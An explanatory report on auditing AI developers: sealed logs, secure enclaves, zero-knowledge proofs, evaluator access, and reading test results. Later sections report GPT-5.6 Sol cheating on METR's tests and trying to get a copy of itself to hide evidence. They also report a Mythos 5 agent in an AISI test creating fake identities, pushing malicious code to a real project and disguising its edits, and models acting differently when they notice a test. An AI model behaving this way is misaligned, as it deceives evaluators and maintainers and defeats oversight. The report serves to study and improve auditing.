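To prove that C belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor C and the hashes d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If the company had changed a comma in C, the auditor would get a different root.

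The auditor doesn't see the other three records, but a hash alone won't hide a record that is easy to guess. If D could only be "passed" or "failed", the auditor could hash both words and see which one gives d. Companies can prevent this by adding random characters to each record before hashing it.

The proof for C needed two extra hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so proving that a record belongs to a log of about a million records (2^20) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The computation is also fast. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on a single Apple computer. Checking one record against the root took about four millionths of a second.

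### Publishing the root

Someone outside the company has to hold the root so that the company can't change old records unnoticed. The company could send its auditor a new root every hour. If it later changed a record from one of those hours, the root recomputed for that hour would not match the one the auditor had kept.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection contributes. They built a recorder for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, and generated an artificial log of 10,000 events. They then tampered with the log at ten positions in four ways. The table shows the share of attempts that each version of the recorder detected.

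| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected edits and deletions everywhere except at the end of the log, where no later link depended on the last record. A *fork* is a second version of the log that has the same beginning as the original and is internally consistent. A company that edits a record and recomputes everything after it has in effect made a fork. An auditor who suspects the company should therefore care most about the last row, where only outside publication helped.

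Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate that publishing roots for 100,000 events, one for every hundred, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. An auditor with a contract hardly needs a blockchain, since the company can send the roots directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler arrangements may be better when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is more useful to parties who can't agree on anyone to hold the roots, such as two rival governments.

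The company can still rewrite any records made since it last published a root. It has less than two minutes to do so if it logs one event per second and publishes a root every hundred events, but up to a week if it publishes weekly. Somebody also has to notice when a root is late, because a company that needs more time to rewrite its log could delay publication.

### Missing records

Numbering the records helps an auditor detect some omissions. If record 4,713 comes right after record 4,711, the auditor can ask for record 4,712. Beshane's recorder also gives a signed receipt for each request, and anyone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record.

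An auditor could collect such receipts by sending requests from ordinary accounts. If 299 requests all turn up in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests are missing. But this test covers only the access routes open to the auditor, so it gives no information about an internal model that only staff can use.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder logs only the tool calls that pass through its gateway. Like Ojewale and colleagues' ledger, it has no record of events that never reach it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

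Records can be missing even if nobody has tried to hide them. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports a test of another agent recorder in ten scenarios. The recorder captured every expected call to a model and every call to a tool through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It also rejected all three kinds of tampering in the test. Yet its average completeness was only about 65% when measured against all the evidence streams the scenarios were supposed to produce. The software didn't yet capture some categories of event, and an auditor who checked only the seals would not have noticed the gaps.

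A record can also disappear in a crash. When a program saves a record, the operating system often keeps it in temporary memory for a while before writing it to permanent storage. If the power fails in between, the user may already have received the model's answer, but the record is gone. Beshane measured the cost of closing this gap:

| When the recorder issues a receipt | Requests per second | Typical delay |
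|---|---|---|
| While the record may still be in temporary memory | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| After the system reports that the record is in permanent storage | About 242 | 16 milliseconds |

A user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice another 16 milliseconds. The lower capacity is more serious, since a popular service may handle thousands of requests per second. Adding more parallel workers did not help, because the recorder stores records one at a time to keep them in order. Beshane tested one computer with a simple text filter in place of an AI model, so the figures for a data centre could be very different. Databases often reduce this kind of slowdown by saving many records in one operation, but Beshane did not test this.

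The recorder marks each receipt to show whether the record was already in permanent storage. This would help an auditor investigate records that are missing after a crash. If the receipt shows that a missing record was not yet in permanent storage, the company may have lost it without wrongdoing. The company would need to explain more if the record had already been stored permanently.

### False entries

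A digital signature shows that somebody used a particular secret key to sign a record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever controls the key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it. Beshane's recorder does not verify the model name, user identity or time that other software supplies, so if that software gives the wrong model name, the hash chain will preserve the error.

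After a break-in, Bindschaedler and colleagues' method can protect records made before the attacker took over the machine, provided that the roots or a copy of the log are already stored elsewhere. It can't show that anything the machine records afterwards is genuine.

Detailed records make some false entries easier to catch. The Agent Flight Recorder stores separate fields for the action the model proposed, the rule the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. If the recorded command only reads a file but the recorded effect is that the file disappeared, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. The fields also speed up searches. In one artificial incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed both the incident and the queries,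 so a real investigation would probably benefit less.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning by design, partly because the reasoning may contain private information and because some model providers may forbid customers to log it. This makes it less useful for an audit of subversion, such as Apollo's at OpenAI, where the reasoning may be the only sign of what the model was trying to do.

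### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment*, or *secure enclave*, is an area of a computer where the hardware isolates a program from everything else on the machine. The hardware encrypts the program's memory so that even the people who operate the machine can't read or change it. It also holds a signing key that they can't extract, and uses this key to produce hardware attestations.

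Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks that an outsider makes on an attestation:

1. The manufacturer's certificates confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The hash of the software in the enclave matches a version that the outsider has approved.
3. The attestation contains a fresh random number chosen by the outsider, which prevents the company from reusing an old attestation.

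Cryptography alone can't show that a log entry was true when it was written, but enclaves can partly solve this problem. If the release check and the program that records its result both run inside an enclave, an engineer can't make the program record a failed check as "passed" without changing the software, which would change its hash. An enclave can't check facts that come from outside, though, so if a manager types in a false reason for an approval, the enclave will sign it.

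Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to run safety tests for two parties who don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The procedure works as follows:

1. Both parties check the enclave's attestation.
2. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions and the test software. They encrypt everything so that only the enclave can read it.
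3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the software, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which refuses to run weights with a different hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

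The last step would fix a weakness of ordinary deployment logs, in which the developer's own software reports which model is running.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the test stage with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave ran on ordinary processors rather than the specialised chips that normally run AI models, so they compared it with ordinary processors outside an enclave and with specialised chips.

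| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | AI chip (Nvidia L40S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of the AI chip, but this ratio matches the price they give for the ordinary processor. By their figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip.

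Most of the slowdown came from the ordinary processor. The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with enclave-capable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, and Cai and colleagues' measurements on an H100 suggest it could be cheaper. However, frontier models need many chips at once, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the protected mode did not yet work across several AI chips.

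The lower test score is also a problem. To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers had to quantise it, while the AI chip ran a more precise version. Their system can prove that the small copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave the same. An audit for dangerous abilities could miss something that only the full model can do.

Companies have begun to try the idea with AI chips. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used enclaves on H100 chips and PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with data that its owner keeps private. The institute hosted a set of biology questions, and Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own. The pilot therefore tested whether the arrangement was practical, and readers can learn little about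 Claude from its results.

OpenMined later announced what it calls the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). It worked with Google, AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI tests. The evaluation used non-public questions. NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations involving sensitive data.

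Developers may install secure hardware for reasons other than audits. Anthropic, for example, wants to use it to protect model weights from theft and to prove that customers' data stays private. If the hardware is already in place, adding an attested audit should cost less.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets somebody prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove that its secret model gave a particular answer to a particular question, and the auditor wouldn't have to trust any special hardware. For a language model, this works roughly as follows:

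1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. Software translates the model's calculations into a long list of simple equations.
3. The developer runs the model on the auditor's question. This produces a value for every unknown in the equations, and the developer keeps these values secret.
4. The software produces a short proof that all the equations hold and that the weights match the published hash.
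5. The auditor's software checks the proof against the question, the answer and the hash. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to a range of small models using *zk-SNARKs*, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. For an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters, a proof took 3.1 seconds. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single step that produces one token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and the developer needed a 219-gigabyte file to create the proof. The auditor could check it in 2.69 seconds.

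South and colleagues found that proof time grows roughly in proportion to the number of equations. If it also grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one token from a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B would take nearly three years with the same method and equipment. This is a rough estimate, and newer methods are faster, but it shows how far the technique was in 2024 from being practical for frontier models.

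South and colleagues suggest that the developer answer customers immediately and produce proofs later, or only when somebody challenges an answer. An auditor could keep thousands of answers and demand proofs for a random few. The developer wouldn't know in advance which ones, so it would risk being caught each time it used a different model.

Researchers have also tried to prove how a model was trained. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to its data and the order in which the model will see it, then proves that each training step was correct, starting from random weights or a public model. An auditor can later ask about the hidden data or weights, such as how many documents mention a certain toxin, and receive an answer with a proof. This would rule out the spliced training transcripts that make compute audits difficult, but it would not show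 whether the developer had secretly trained another model.

Scale is still the main obstacle. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, later work tries to combine the proofs for many training steps more efficiently, which is essential for moving beyond toy examples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training steps and proves only that a finished model reaches a stated result on data the auditor chose. Longer training therefore doesn't make the proof longer, but the proof doesn't show what data or how much compute went into the model. The prototype measured the main operations of a language model, which is some way short of auditing a frontier system. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs still took too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

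Auditors should also check what a proof proves. Beshane removed a zero-knowledge component from an earlier version of the recorder because it was a dummy unconnected to the decisions being recorded. A customer who read only that the product used zero-knowledge proofs would have been falsely reassured.

### Objections

Critics of secure enclaves point out that they replace trust in the developer with trust in the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware that weakened its protection. The manufacturer also may not be independent of the developer. If Google ran an attested audit on its own AI chips, the company under audit would also have designed the hardware used to authenticate the result.

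Auditors can reduce this risk but not remove it. An attestation covers the low-level software on the chip, so auditors can reject versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But the weights and questions then have to be on all of the machines, and a flaw in any one machine could leak them. One reputable manufacturer is probably enough for an audit of a company that is merely careless, but two rival states would want more.

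Even with better hashes, the company still chooses what enters the log. But sealed logs make selective recording riskier, because the company has to decide what to leave out before it knows which events will matter. With an ordinary log, it can wait to decide until the auditor asks. The auditor can also compare the sealed logs with other evidence, such as the chip-hours from compute accounting.

A proven result is, as South and colleagues write, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Suppose an enclave certifies that a model refused all 500 questions about nerve agents. If every question named the agent openly, the result gives little idea of how the model would respond to a disguised request. Outsiders can't notice this weakness because the questions are secret. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor therefore agrees the questions and test software with a regulator beforehand.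 At least one of them needs to know enough chemistry to notice gaps in the questions.

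## Tests run by outside evaluators

To check claims about a model's dispositions, evaluators create situations that ordinary use may never have produced and record what the model does. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent needs a person to play the part of a skilled chemist, because the deployment logs may not include such a user.

Success in a capability test is easier to interpret than failure. Writing a working attack program shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded on another attempt, with a better prompt, or with a filter switched off. The same is true of tests of behaviour. One run in which a model disables its monitoring shows that it sometimes does this, but a model that does so in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without doing it.

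Most safety claims are that a model can't or won't do something. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time deciding how to interpret tests that found nothing, and the interpretation depends heavily on what access they had.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes which techniques each kind of access allows.

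| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Standard tests, and attacks by hand or by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Any operation on the model, but no copy of its weights | Attacks through the model's internals, study of its inner workings, further training |
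| White-box | Everything, including the weights | The same work on the evaluator's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Checks of how the developer trained and tested the model |

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access and a few documents. They argued that this was not enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones to try, and may miss an unusual phrase that makes a model drop its safeguards. With access to the internals, software can calculate the model's *gradients*, which show how small changes to an input would shift the output, and use them to search for such a phrase.

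The evaluator can also train the model a little further. Suppose a model refuses every question about nerve agents, but answers them accurately after brief training on material that doesn't mention chemistry. The knowledge must already have been in the model, and anyone who stole the weights could extract it the same way.

A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the tester may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

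Three of the paper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models and would benefit from wider access. Developers also have an interest in how much access auditors get. While lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed in a submission that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite the submission and call the claim unsubstantiated.

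*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any audit because they produce concrete evidence about the system under examination. Auditors can repeat them easily and use them on any type of model, and they involve less risk than deeper access. The paper also describes the results as faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if evaluators and customers get the same system, and if the model behaves the same way during tests as in ordinary use.

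The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. An evaluator who has watched a model break into a test server doesn't need the model's weights to conclude that it can do so. The weights matter more when the model fails the test and the developer wants to claim that it can't break in. De facto white-box access seems a sensible compromise, because the evaluator can run the strongest tests while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

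### Access in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few got early or privileged access. Some government institutes had seen models' written reasoning and internal documents, but access to other internals was rare.

Outside evaluators got more access in 2026. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its internal practices. METR did not report receiving the model's weights. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would get access similar to an employee's, NPR reported. OpenAI's November agreements cover source code and training data.

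Outside evaluators' access to models has grown faster than the time they get to test them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. With only a week, even an evaluator with full access to a model's internals may have to rely on standard black-box tests.

### Three readings of one result

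METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model works on each task through software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's *50% time horizon*.

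GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

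The transcripts recorded what the model did, but METR had to decide how to count it.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with software it never wrote, although finding the exploits took some skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

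The estimates differ so much partly because METR has to extend a curve beyond its data. A simplified version of the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

The slope describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented slope of 0.6, a model that completes 55% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of about 11 hours. At 79% the horizon is 71 hours, and at 89% it is about 270 hours. In a test with 20 such tasks, reclassifying seven failed runs as successes would raise the horizon from about 11 hours to about 270.

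METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. A single scoring decision changed its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 24. By comparison, METR had estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, where the top is less than five times the bottom.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is plausible, but METR based it partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication.

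METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator who worded the instructions slightly differently could have recorded a different rate for the same model on the same tasks.

### When the test is wrong

In METR's case, people had to interpret what the model did. Sometimes the scoring software is at fault, and the log accurately records a meaningless result.

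SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to measure their models' progress. Each problem comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests, and writes a change to the code. Software then runs one set of tests to check that the change fixes the problem and another to check that it hasn't broken anything else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

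In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

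Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular solution and rejected others that worked. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem and still fail because it had chosen another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

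The 59.4% comes to 82 problems. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model could legitimately score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. The scoring logs would have accurately recorded that the model failed, but only somebody who read the problem and its tests could tell that the model's solution was correct.

The audit also doesn't show how common such faults are in the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model struggled with.

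OpenAI found another fault that pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software, which suggests that the release notes were in its training data.

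To check more widely for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. Another model judged how much the three revealed, and people then checked the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

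Faulty tests lower a model's score, and memorised solutions raise it. An auditor can't assume the two errors cancel out, because the size of each depends on the model. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. But NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the newer set's 731 public problems.

### 122 runs on the open internet

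A correct score can also omit the most important thing that happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent must complete a hacking exercise, such as finding protected data. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

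On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security software raised an alarm because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the behaviour to between 25 and 28 July, so it may have continued for up to three days before anybody noticed.

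The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automatic scanning and expert reading. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. A score for the exercise would not have shown these actions, because it measures how well the agent hacked the simulated network. The security alarm showed that something unusual was happening, but not what the agent was trying to do.

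The reviewers also had to work out how the actions were related, because they were not independent. AISI traced most of them to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. By a simple count, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but a fresh set of 43 runs without those accounts might give a very different figure.

The clean records of the other models are not very reassuring either. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 44 runs in total, an average of fewer than nine each. A model that misbehaved in 20% of runs would have a 13% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

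Reading the runs also revealed mistakes by AISI. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to exceed its limits to solve the exercise. This explains some of the behaviour, but some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. The prompts did not list "unsanctioned" actions, so somebody had to decide which actions counted.

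AISI later searched its older records for similar behaviour. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. At one minute per message, a person would need more than 30 working years to read them, so software had to do most of the scanning. The strength of the search as evidence depends on how well the software recognises misbehaviour that nobody has described to it.

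### Models that notice the test

These methods all rely on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and that they behaved better when they wrote this. Transluce's experiment with different requesters found a similar but small effect.

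Models' awareness of being tested has become a more pressing problem. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote of AI models, in an open statement quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave better to pass, or it may attack a website that it would have left alone if it had known the website was real. According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026), Mythos 5 first reasoned in AISI's test that the whole internet might be a simulation. It later concluded that GitHub, where it had posted the malicious code, was probably real, and it continued. AISI, more cautiously, describes the evidence as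 mixed and can't say with certainty when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

The records therefore don't establish what the agent would do outside a test, especially since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

METR considers GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour a reassuring sign about OpenAI, because the company detected it, reported it to METR and avoided training the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. METR expects that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR might worry more if a future model behaved much better in tests, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

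The first half of this argument is weaker than the second, because a monitoring system that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss careful concealment. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR is right that a clean result would have two explanations and that a test before release can't tell them apart. It says that telling them apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

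A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests look more like ordinary work. They could also run the same task with and without signs of a test and measure the difference in the model's behavior. Finding no difference is moderately good evidence that testing doesn't change how the model behaves, unless it noticed the test both times.

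### Weak testers and artificial settings

Drawing out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*. If an evaluator does it badly, the model will look safer than it is. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing a working attack program on each attempt. An evaluator who lets it try ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who lets the same model try 100 times has an 87% chance. The evaluator's log would most likely contain ten genuine failures.

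Refusals cause a similar error. If a model declines a dangerous task, the scoring software may record that the model can't do it. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with few safeguards, like the one METR used. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers may also need specialist knowledge, such as unusual ways of writing a chemical's name that could get past a filter. Few people have both this knowledge and skill in elicitation, and the Forum acknowledges that even expert teams may miss attacks that others find only after release.

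A well-run test may also measure the wrong thing. Questions about dangerous germs may test general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and hacking exercises may test puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack real systems. Such tests can overstate or understate the danger, and a longer log of the same exercises would not show which error occurred.

The models AISI tested had open internet access and no hacking filters, and AISI stresses that the public can't get them in that form. Its findings are therefore evidence of what the models can do, but not of how often they would do it for an ordinary customer. A careful auditor would also test the models with every safeguard switched on.

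Agents make this problem worse. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. AISI's agents left messages and accounts for one another, which testing one agent at a time would not have shown.

Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results apply outside the specific settings of the test. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. This claim covers only current models and one kind of motive, so it is easier to support than a general claim that the models are safe.

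### What software can take over

Software can already do most of the mechanical work of a test. It can give a model the same task a thousand times, vary the wording, save every transcript, and apply a fixed scoring rule, all faster than people can and without tiring. Running the test in a secure enclave can also prove that nobody changed the model or the questions, but it would not have fixed the faulty tests in SWE-bench.

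Before testing starts, evaluators have to decide what to test. They describe the danger in a *threat model*, which sets out who might cause harm, with what resources, and how. For a model that only a few organisations can use, the Forum recommends concentrating on sophisticated attackers. For a public product, testers must also consider what a persistent amateur could achieve. Brundage and colleagues found that neither companies nor evaluators usually publish detailed threat models, so readers often can't tell which attackers a reassuring result covers.

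Deciding what counts as failure also takes judgement, as METR's three readings show. Once METR has defined cheating, a program can check every run for it. But when a model finds a new way to cheat, a person has to notice it and decide whether the definition covers it.

AI models can help with parts of this. OpenAI's audit used them to question other models, and AISI used automatic scanning to narrow down what its experts had to read. In both cases, people checked important results. This makes sense when the software is good at finding cases worth checking, because a person can quickly reject a false alarm. It protects much less against the cases the software never flags.

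### Human evaluators also make mistakes

One objection is that people aren't reliable either, and the SWE-bench case supports it. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems. Three experts independently reviewed every problem, but at least 82 with serious faults still got through. AISI's staff wrote the misconfigured prompts, and AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

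Adding reviewers helps less when they all overlook the same faults. If three reviewers each miss half of the faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fault in eight. But engineers who know the intended solution to a problem may all fail to imagine a different one, in which case the third review adds little.

People also disagree, and simple percentages can hide how much. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 runs and label 100 of them as cheating. They agree on 900 runs, which sounds good. But only 50 of the runs they flagged are the same, and they would have agreed on about 820 by labelling at random. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called *Cohen's kappa*:

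(900 − 820) ÷ (1,000 − 820) ≈ 0.44

On a chance-corrected agreement score, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's post gives no such score for its engineers, so readers can't tell how many of the 138 verdicts were close calls. Auditors could report this score for any judgement that a conclusion depends on.

Better training or clearer instructions would sometimes reduce disagreement between reviewers, but two evaluators may also disagree because they want to measure different things. One who cares about honest software development will count an exploit as a failure, while one who worries about hacking may count it as a sign of dangerous skill. METR dealt with this by publishing the result for each way of counting, so readers who reject its standard method can still use the evaluation.

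## Documents, interviews and the independence of auditors

Developers also make judgement calls, often with more at stake than how to score a test. Staff decide whether a poor result should delay a release and who may overrule the safety team, and logs contain little about how they decided. Suppose a release log has the line "Model 7, approved, 3 May, 16:10". The minutes of that afternoon's meeting might show that a committee discussed a failed test and accepted the risk. The head of safety might tell an auditor that she had asked for another week and that the minutes leave this out. The auditor would then know who decided and what they considered, and could check whether company policy allowed the committee to overrule her.

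People write minutes knowing that others will read them, and sometimes write them long after the meeting. Staff forget things or protect colleagues. An auditor therefore has to compare the documents with what staff say, and both with any available logs. Two reviews by METR show how much this can establish in practice.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

A *risk report* is a document in which a developer argues from evidence how dangerous its models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They covered nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and gave three general reasons for thinking sabotage unlikely: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long,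 complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and showed it much more than the public saw, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also received sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

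METR then sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR's own assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The list included these assumptions:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning.
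- No earlier version of the model had deliberately done badly on a test.

The answers were representations, so METR looked for ways to check them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers so that anyone who noticed an error could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system, and METR could also contact other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

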